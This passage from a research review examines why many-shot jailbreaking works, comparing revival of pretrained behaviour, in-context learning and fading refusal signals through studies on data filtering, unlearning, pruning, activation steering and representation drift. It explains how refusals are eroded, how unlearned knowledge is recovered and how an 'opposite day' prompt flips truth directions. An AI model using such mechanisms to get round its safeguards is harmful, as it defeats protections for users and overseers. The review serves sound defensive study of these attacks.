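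Models treated with circuit breaking answered badly even when the abstract was in the prompt, and with sixteen examples they scored lower than the filtered models. The later training showed that the knowledge was still in their weights, so a suppressed ability can survive even when a short prompt doesn't bring it back. The examples probably failed because circuit breaking also disrupts how a model reads text on the topic, which makes examples on that topic much less effective.

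### How thorough a filter has to be

The reliability of this kind of test depends on how thoroughly the filter removes the material from the training data. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents. Some of those documents contained a stray sentence of French, such as a quoted saying, and researchers found that the right context could get the model to produce basic French. The better explanation is that these scattered sentences had taught GPT-2 a little French, which the prompt revived. Anyone who assumed that the training documents contained only English would instead have concluded that the prompt had taught it French.

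Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In the most thorough version, they replaced each medical token with a blank marker and did not train the model to predict it. To predict medical text as well as the largest filtered model, an unfiltered model would need only about 1/7,000 as much computation. When whole documents were filtered instead, it would need about 1/30 as much. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

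Filtering became more effective as the models grew, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend might reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages the filter misses, or from a few examples in its prompt. They did not test learning from the prompt, which is the possibility that matters for many-shot jailbreaking. Their largest model was also far smaller than the models people use today.

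### Telling hidden knowledge from removed knowledge

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) sets a strict standard for removal. A method has removed a fact only if it would have left the same weights, apart from chance variation, if the fact had been different. For example, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, a model that had lost the date would have ended up with the same weights.

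To check whether unlearning has removed facts from a model, researchers have often retrained the model on those facts and timed how quickly it recovered them. But a quick recovery could mean either that the facts were still there or that the model learns quickly. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by retraining on some facts and testing on others. They divided a set of independent facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events, into five groups and applied an unlearning method to all of them. Then they retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. Knowing the year of one event doesn't help the model work out the year of another, so the retraining couldn't have taught it the answers to the test, and any it got right must already have been in the weights.

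Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B, then retrained the model on some of the unlearned facts and tested it on the rest. Most of the facts learned in pretraining were recoverable. Accuracy on those left out of the retraining returned to at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same retraining. As a control, they took a model that had never seen a list of invented people's birthdays and trained it on part of the list. Its best score on the remainder was 31%, not much above the 25% expected from guessing, so learning some of the birthdays had barely helped with the others.

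The result was different for facts that a model had learned in fine-tuning. When Deeb and Roger first taught a model the invented birthdays and then applied the unlearning methods, two of the three methods kept recovery below 35%, not far above chance. They suspect that changes made by fine-tuning are shallow and easy to reverse. This is only one dataset, but it suggests that a behaviour added by fine-tuning and then suppressed, which would let the separating experiment run on less compute, may be a poor substitute for one absorbed in pretraining.

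The method can prove that a fact was present but not that it is gone, because a model might hide each fact separately. Deeb and Roger tried to create such a case by making a model hide some people's birthdays while still giving others. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining on some of them quickly brought accuracy on the rest back up to 83%.

These experiments all used training rather than prompts. The same design would work with a prompt that contained some of the removed facts and asked about the others. The sixteen-example test by O'Brien and colleagues comes close to this, but many-shot jailbreaking typically uses many more examples.

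### An ability behind a refusal

The reverse case starts with an ability that is certainly there. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, took models that were good at school mathematics and biology questions and made them refuse those subjects. They did this with a standing instruction or by fine-tuning, then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get the models answering again and marked the answers. Their measure is the share of the original accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

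**jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy of the jailbroken answers) / original accuracy**

Jailbroken accuracy is measured only on the questions that the model answers. A model that used to get 90% right and now gets 45% of its answers right has a tax of 50%.

Llama 3.1 70B originally scored 94% in mathematics and 79% in biology. When it was instructed to refuse such questions and then given many-shot prompts with 50 to 200 examples, it kept most of its accuracy on the questions it answered. Some other attacks lowered accuracy far more, and one that repeatedly rewrites the request lowered models' accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. Because the attack itself can lower accuracy, a useless answer from a jailbroken model is poor evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

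The many-shot result fits the view that the examples gave access to an existing ability, since the biology examples could hardly have taught the model the answers to other biology questions. But the evidence is limited, because the many-shot prompts drew answers to fewer than 20% of the biology questions, and those may not have been typical. The test was also a weak one, because an instruction to refuse doesn't change the weights, so the ability unsurprisingly survived it. Fine-tuning a model to refuse imitates safety training better. Further fine-tuning could undo those refusals with little lasting damage, so that kind of training had not destroyed the ability either.

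The result doesn't help to choose between revival and weakened refusal, because answering a mathematics question is what an assistant does by default.

### Filtering out a disposition

Nearly all of this evidence concerns knowledge. Dispositions are harder to filter, and another of Rathi and Radford's experiments suggests why. When they trained their models to refuse medical questions, the models that had never seen medical tokens learned to do so better than the unfiltered one. Rathi and Radford think such a model only has to notice that the words are unfamiliar. Toxic text consists mostly of ordinary words used cruelly, so a model can't recognise it that way, and filtering out insults still leaves a model with everything it needs to compose one.

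Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, did filter for harmful content in general. They scored web text for safety and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it. All the models then received the same kind of assistant training, including practice in refusing, and were fine-tuned on school mathematics, which tends to erode refusals. The table shows how often they complied with harmful requests after this fine-tuning. From the third row on, each row adds material to the one before.

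| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered (%) |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8 |
| Only the safest text | 43.8 |
| Plus harmful text rewritten to explain its risks | 33.6 |
| Plus examples of refusals | 25.1 |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0 |

Filtering alone made the models slightly worse. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen harmful material can't learn how to respond to it. The strict version of revival doesn't predict this result, since less bad behaviour in pretraining should mean a lower prior for it. However, a model can learn to comply from assistant training alone, and if it understands harm poorly, it may not recognise which requests it should refuse.

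O'Brien and colleagues later tested two of their models, one filtered for toxic and harmful text and one not, with prompts full of harmful requests and compliant answers, which Maini and colleagues had not used in these tests. They then made new requests and had GPT-4o grade the replies. The filtered models, with and without added defences, were substantially more vulnerable on average than the unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues infer that filtering can keep precise knowledge out of a model but can't reliably prevent a general tendency, such as toxicity or willingness to comply.

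At first, this looks like the best evidence yet for new learning, because the model trained on a smaller amount of harmful text was easier to jailbreak.

But weak refusals explain the result just as well. If the filtered model had learned less about what makes a request harmful, fewer examples would overcome its refusals, whether or not those examples taught it anything. Plotting each model's answers against the number of examples would help distinguish a weaker starting point from faster learning. The models were also small, and a filter that scores whole passages can miss much of what it is meant to remove, as GPT-2's French shows.

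### Removing the ability to give harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, pruned finished models. They collected harmful answers from jailbroken copies, estimated how much each weight contributed to those answers, and set to zero the weights that mattered for them but not for ordinary tasks, at most about one weight in 100,000. The pruned models gave far fewer harmful answers under several kinds of attack, and many-shot prompts also worked less well on them than on the originals. Refusals don't fully explain this, because when the researchers disabled refusals as well, the models often produced incoherent text instead of a usable answer.

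The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were harmful, so they had kept much of the knowledge. Fine-tuning on just 30 harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, though some had the right form but little substance.

This favours revival, because the attack seems to depend on mechanisms the model already has. If a prompt could easily teach a model to give harmful answers from scratch, removing so few weights should have mattered less. But the pruned models also refused more harmless requests and followed instructions less well, so they may have been worse at following examples of any kind. The missing weights might also be needed to write a harmful answer, whether the disposition to write it comes from pretraining or from the prompt.

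### The missing study

No published study appears to have given many-shot prompts to a model whose pretraining text is known to have lacked the harmful disposition being tested. The test on the filtered 1.7-billion-parameter models comes closest, but it measured compliance, which assistant training teaches anyway. Measuring insults or an invented manner of responding would make a better test. Cost needn't rule out such a study, since university researchers have already pretrained models of that size. However, models that small may learn less from examples than larger ones.

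## Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can record a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads a prompt, and change them to see how its answers are affected. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in these activations. For example, a passage about cruelty shifts the activations in a different direction from a passage about tax law. The two explanations of many-shot jailbreaking predict different things about these directions.

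| | Revival | New learning | Weakened refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What harmful examples do | Shift activations along a direction that already encoded the behaviour | Build a representation that was not there before the prompt | Make the signal that precedes a refusal fade |
| What happens if researchers block the old direction | The attack fails | The attack still works | Little changes |
| What happens if they restore the refusal signal | The model refuses harmful requests but still insults people | Same as for revival | The attack fails |

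Most published work concerns the first row. It is the weakest of these tests, because a direction can become more active without causing anything.

### Examples and steering on one scale

Activation steering adds a direction to a model's activations while the model processes a prompt. Adding a direction that represents flattery should make the model's responses more flattering, and subtracting it should make them less so.

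The March 2026 revision of *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, combines steering with many-shot prompts. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it agreed with statements that would reveal one of five traits: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism, and the belief that life has no meaning. The prompts contained up to 128 example answers consistent with the trait.

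For each trait they also calculated a steering direction, the difference between the model's average activations after answers that matched the trait and after answers that didn't. The prompts used for this contained no examples, so the direction was already in the model before it saw any. The matching answer was "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so the direction doesn't just favour agreement.

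They then fitted one equation to each trait:

**log odds = a × m + b + γ × N^(1−α)**

- The log odds are those of an answer that matches the trait.
- m is the strength of the steering, and a is how much the model responds to it.
- b is the log prior odds, the starting point with no steering and no examples.
- N is the number of shots, and γ sets how much they count.
- α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly further examples lose their effect.

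This is the two-behaviour formula with two changes. Steering adds a fixed amount to the log odds, as a change in the prior would, and each new example counts for less than the one before. Bigelow and colleagues made the second change to match the power laws in earlier work.

Suppose α = 0.5 and γ = 1, with no steering (m = 0). The log odds are then b + √N, and the model switches to the trait when they reach zero. If b = −4, a prior of about 2%, the model switches at 16 shots. If b = −8, a prior of about 0.03%, it switches at 64. In the second case, steering that adds 2 to the log odds would lower the switch point to 36 shots, and steering that subtracts 2 would raise it to 100.

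The equation also weakens an objection to the strict version of revival, which is that safety training seemed to multiply the number of shots an attacker needed rather than add a fixed number. When each additional example has less effect than the one before, the number of extra shots needed grows with the target success rate. In the worked example, lowering b from −4 to −8 means the attacker needs 48 more shots to reach even odds and 64 more to reach 88%. A change in the prior alone could therefore look a little like multiplication over the range an experiment covers.

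The equation's predictions correlated closely with the model's behaviour (r = 0.98, averaged over the five traits) and with the number of shots at which the model switched (r = 0.97). Results were similar for Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B, the last of which needed only a few examples to adopt a trait.

These figures are weaker evidence for the equation than they look. Bigelow and colleagues tested it on steering strengths that they had left out of the fit, but they fitted its values separately for each trait, so they did not test whether it could predict a new trait. Much of the data also lies on plateaus where the model almost always gives the matching answer, and any curve that rises from near 0 to near 1 in about the right place will correlate well with such data. Steering also worked in only one or a few layers of each model. Very strong steering reduced the answers to chance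 level, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

Still, steering with a direction calculated without examples changed how many examples the model needed, by a predictable amount. That is hard to explain if examples and steering work in unrelated ways. The revival reading explains it easily, since examples and steering would both be pushing the model towards a character it had learned in pretraining.

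### The same equation fits a rule the model has to learn

The control task shows that the fit gives little support to that explanation. Bigelow and colleagues gave the model sentences about finance with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" rotated, so that each label took over another's meaning. The model had to work out this mapping from the examples. A habit of giving wrong answers would not have been enough, because every sentence has two wrong labels and only one of them follows the rule.

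The same equation predicted its behaviour with r = 0.96, even though the rule required more shots than the character traits did. A close fit therefore doesn't show that the examples revived anything. The same limit applies to Arora and colleagues' law.

The steering direction also doesn't prove that the behaviour came from pretraining. The researchers could calculate one for the rotated labels by comparing the rotated answers with the usual ones, even though pretraining is very unlikely to have taught the model to rotate labels on financial news.

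If character traits are old behaviours and rotated labels are a new rule, the extra shots might measure how much easier it is for the model to revive a behaviour than to learn a rule. They might also reflect the number of possible answers, or how strongly the model favours the usual labels. One task of each kind would be too few to tell, and five of one kind against one of the other isn't much better.

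### A direction can change its meaning

If many-shot jailbreaking revives pretraining behaviour, the examples should move the model's activations along the direction that represented the behaviour before the examples were added. To test this, researchers have to assume that the direction represents the same thing at the end of a long prompt as at the beginning.

An exploratory test by Bigelow and colleagues casts doubt on that. They recalculated the direction for psychopathy with examples already in the prompt, and its similarity to the original dropped sharply after a single example. When they scaled the new directions to the original's length, steering with them also had a weaker effect. The researchers found this counterintuitive and could not explain it.

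The model may have begun to form a new representation of the behaviour from the examples, as the new-learning reading predicts. A more ordinary explanation is that an answer that breaks the prompt's pattern is surprising, and the difference between a matching and a non-matching answer will partly reflect that surprise.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a more drastic change in Gemma 3 27B. They located directions that separated true answers from false ones and ethical answers from unethical ones. Then they told the model it was "opposite day" and added two examples of reversed answers. Both directions flipped, so false answers now fell on the "true" side. The model's accuracy on basic factual questions fell from 99% to 12%.

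The researchers suspected they had found a direction for "the answer I should give", which normally coincides with the truth. They fitted a more robust direction that did not flip on opposite day. It still flipped in longer conversations, but only for questions related to the conversation. After the assistant praised the spiritual power of chakras, the model got every question about chakras wrong but still answered 95% of general questions correctly.

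As in many-shot prompts, other people or models had written the assistant's lines in these conversations, and Gemma behaved much as it did after a conversation of its own. Science-fiction stories on similar themes had far less effect, a gap like the one Liu and colleagues found between assistant replies and documents. When the conversation was an argument between two copies of a model, the representations switched back and forth with the speaker. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model was playing whichever role the conversation gave it, and that its underlying knowledge had not changed.

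That conclusion fits the revival reading, because a model can only play a role it understands. But the method becomes harder to trust. If the "ethics" direction can reverse within a few turns, a change along it over two hundred examples might mean either that the model has become less ethical or that the direction no longer tracks ethics. Lampinen and colleagues also found that the same steering could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. The fixed shift in Bigelow and colleagues' equation may therefore hold for short answers about a character trait but not in general.

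### What a prompt can build

Many-shot jailbreaking can be new learning only if prompts can create representations, and in at least one harmless task they can. In *ICLR*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" on an invisible grid and generated prompts by moving at random from each word to one of its neighbours. As the prompts grew longer, Llama-3.1-8B's activations for the words came to form the shape of the grid. Shortly after that shape appeared, the model became much better at naming a word that could come next. Copying pairs from earlier in the prompt could not account for the improvement.

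They repeated the test with the days of the week arranged in a scrambled order around a ring. Models already represent the days as a circle in their usual order, and that circle remained the most prominent pattern in the activations. The scrambled ring also appeared, but more faintly. With enough context, the model still followed the scrambled order.

An old representation can dominate the activations while a new, fainter one guides the answer. Someone who looked only for the old circle would have found it, and might have credited it with behaviour it didn't produce. Researchers studying many-shot jailbreaking could make the same mistake if they read too much into the most visible representation.

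A model can also build a representation from its prompt and largely fail to use it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, gave the same kind of task to four open models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families. The models represented the grid about equally well whether the walk appeared in the user's message or at the start of their own reply, but they reliably named a valid next word only when it appeared in their reply. So if a new structure appeared inside a model after two hundred harmful examples, that would not prove the model had learned its bad behaviour from them unless altering the structure changed its answers.

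An appendix by Anil and colleagues describes a mixture of what the model had already learned and what it learned from the prompt. They used 1,000 ordinary conversations to calculate the direction in the model's activations that separates the user's label from the assistant's. Then they replaced the labels in other conversations with unrelated words, such as "banana" for the user and "orange" for the assistant. Over the first few exchanges, the activations at "banana" became more like those for the user's label, and the activations at "orange" became more like those for the assistant's. When a conversation opened with the assistant speaking, which is unusual, the activations matched the opposite labels at first and then switched to the correct ones.

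The model already had a distinction between user and assistant, and it learned from the prompt which word stood for which. This may be another reason why new labels did not stop the attack on Claude 2.0. Harmful behaviour could work the same way, with the prompt linking a kind of nastiness the model had already learned to a new trigger. But the label experiment contained no harmful examples, and Anil and colleagues did not steer along the direction to test whether it affected the model's replies.

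### The fading refusal signal

Chen and colleagues recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single harmful request as they put more harmful examples in front of it. They plotted these activations on two axes that captured most of the variation among ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. With one example, the request fell among the harmful prompts. It moved closer to the harmless prompts with two, four and eight examples, and with sixteen it was on the harmless side.

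The map fits their view that the examples act like fine-tuning, but it shows only where prompts of different lengths moved the model's representation of the request, not whether fine-tuning on the same examples would have moved it to the same place.

A fading refusal signal explains the drift at least as naturally, given how the researchers made the map. A model's refusal direction is its average activation for harmful prompts minus its average for harmless ones, as *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) explains. The map is based on differences between the same two kinds of prompt, so it will pick up much the same thing, and Chen and colleagues say that its main axis often lines up with the model's "safety vector". *Beyond Surface Alignment* also reports that activations align less with the refusal direction under other kinds of jailbreak, so the drift may not be specific to many-shot prompts.

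A map like this also cannot separate refusing from recognising harm. Chua and colleagues found separate signals for the two, which diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and the same structure appeared in five model families. If a request drifts towards the harmless prompts, the model may no longer register it as harmful, or it may equally still register the harm but no longer be preparing to refuse. Both cases are compatible with either revival or new learning.

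The drift doesn't determine whether the model will comply, either. In Qwen, 16 examples moved the request all the way to the harmless side of the map, but the attack succeeded on only 22% of requests with 32 examples and 39.5% with 256. The comparison is rough because the map shows one request, while the success rates cover a whole benchmark. Still, if crossing to the harmless side were enough to make Qwen comply, we would expect a much higher rate.

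### Having a concept is not having a disposition

Suppose researchers find a direction for cruelty in a safety-trained model, check that it was there before the prompt, and watch it grow more active as the prompt fills with insults. This would show that a concept of cruelty survived safety training, but not that a cruel character survived and the examples reactivated it. A model needs the concept to recognise cruelty and refuse to take part in it. For example, a model that moderates comments has to tell an insult from a joke, and reading two hundred insults should activate its concept of an insult whether or not it is about to write one.

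Work on "persona vectors", which are directions for character traits, faces this problem. *Persona vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues, proposes using them to monitor and control a model's character, and Liu and colleagues cite it among studies showing that context can bring out character traits. If activation along a persona vector rises with the number of harmful examples, the model may be taking on the trait or representing it as a feature of the text it reads. The rise would be better evidence of a disposition if it predicted which replies would be cruel among prompts with equally cruel examples.

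A model can recognise a request as harmful and still comply. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that the internal signal for harm can be as strong when a model complies as when it refuses. If the signal is the same in both cases, it is little help in predicting which the model will do.

A direction that exists before the prompt could come from safety training rather than pretraining. Safety training involves large numbers of harmful requests, so it could sharpen a model's concept of harm while making harmful behaviour less likely. Bigelow and colleagues tested only models already trained as assistants, and that training could have partly shaped the directions they found. Finding the same direction in the base model would remove this doubt, but it would not show whether the direction represented a disposition or only a concept.

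Steering partly answers the objection. If adding a direction makes a model give a psychopath's answers, the direction evidently does more than recognise psychopathy. But steering forces the activations into a state they might not reach on their own. Each answer was also a single "yes" or "no", and picking the one a psychopath would give takes little more than an understanding of psychopaths. The disposition corresponds to b in the equation, and safety training could make b arbitrarily low while leaving the direction intact.

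An experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how a direction can track bad behaviour without controlling it. They searched GPT-OSS-20B for a direction specific to prompts that combined harmful advice with an instruction to continue in the same style. The direction they found using financial advice also picked out that combination in new questions and in advice about extreme sports. None of 100 random directions did as well.

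They then steered the model with this direction. Without steering, the model gave misaligned replies to 20.3% of the prompts that told it to continue harmful financial advice. Subtracting the direction at three increasing strengths gave rates of 12.5%, 12.5% and 18.8%, so the strongest subtraction had the least effect. Subtracting random directions gave rates from 6% to 22%. Adding the direction lowered the rate to 9.4%, when it should have raised it.

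The published averages point to one possible reason. With harmful advice, activity along the direction was slightly lower when the prompt told the model to continue than when it didn't (232.4 against 235.8). The contrast must therefore have come from the safe advice, where the same instruction lowered the activity much more. A direction like that distinguishes between kinds of prompt, so there was little reason to expect it to control misbehaviour. Liu and colleagues make no causal claim about it. Their result doesn't rule out a harmful character inside GPT-OSS-20B, since another direction, or several together, might have controlled the replies.
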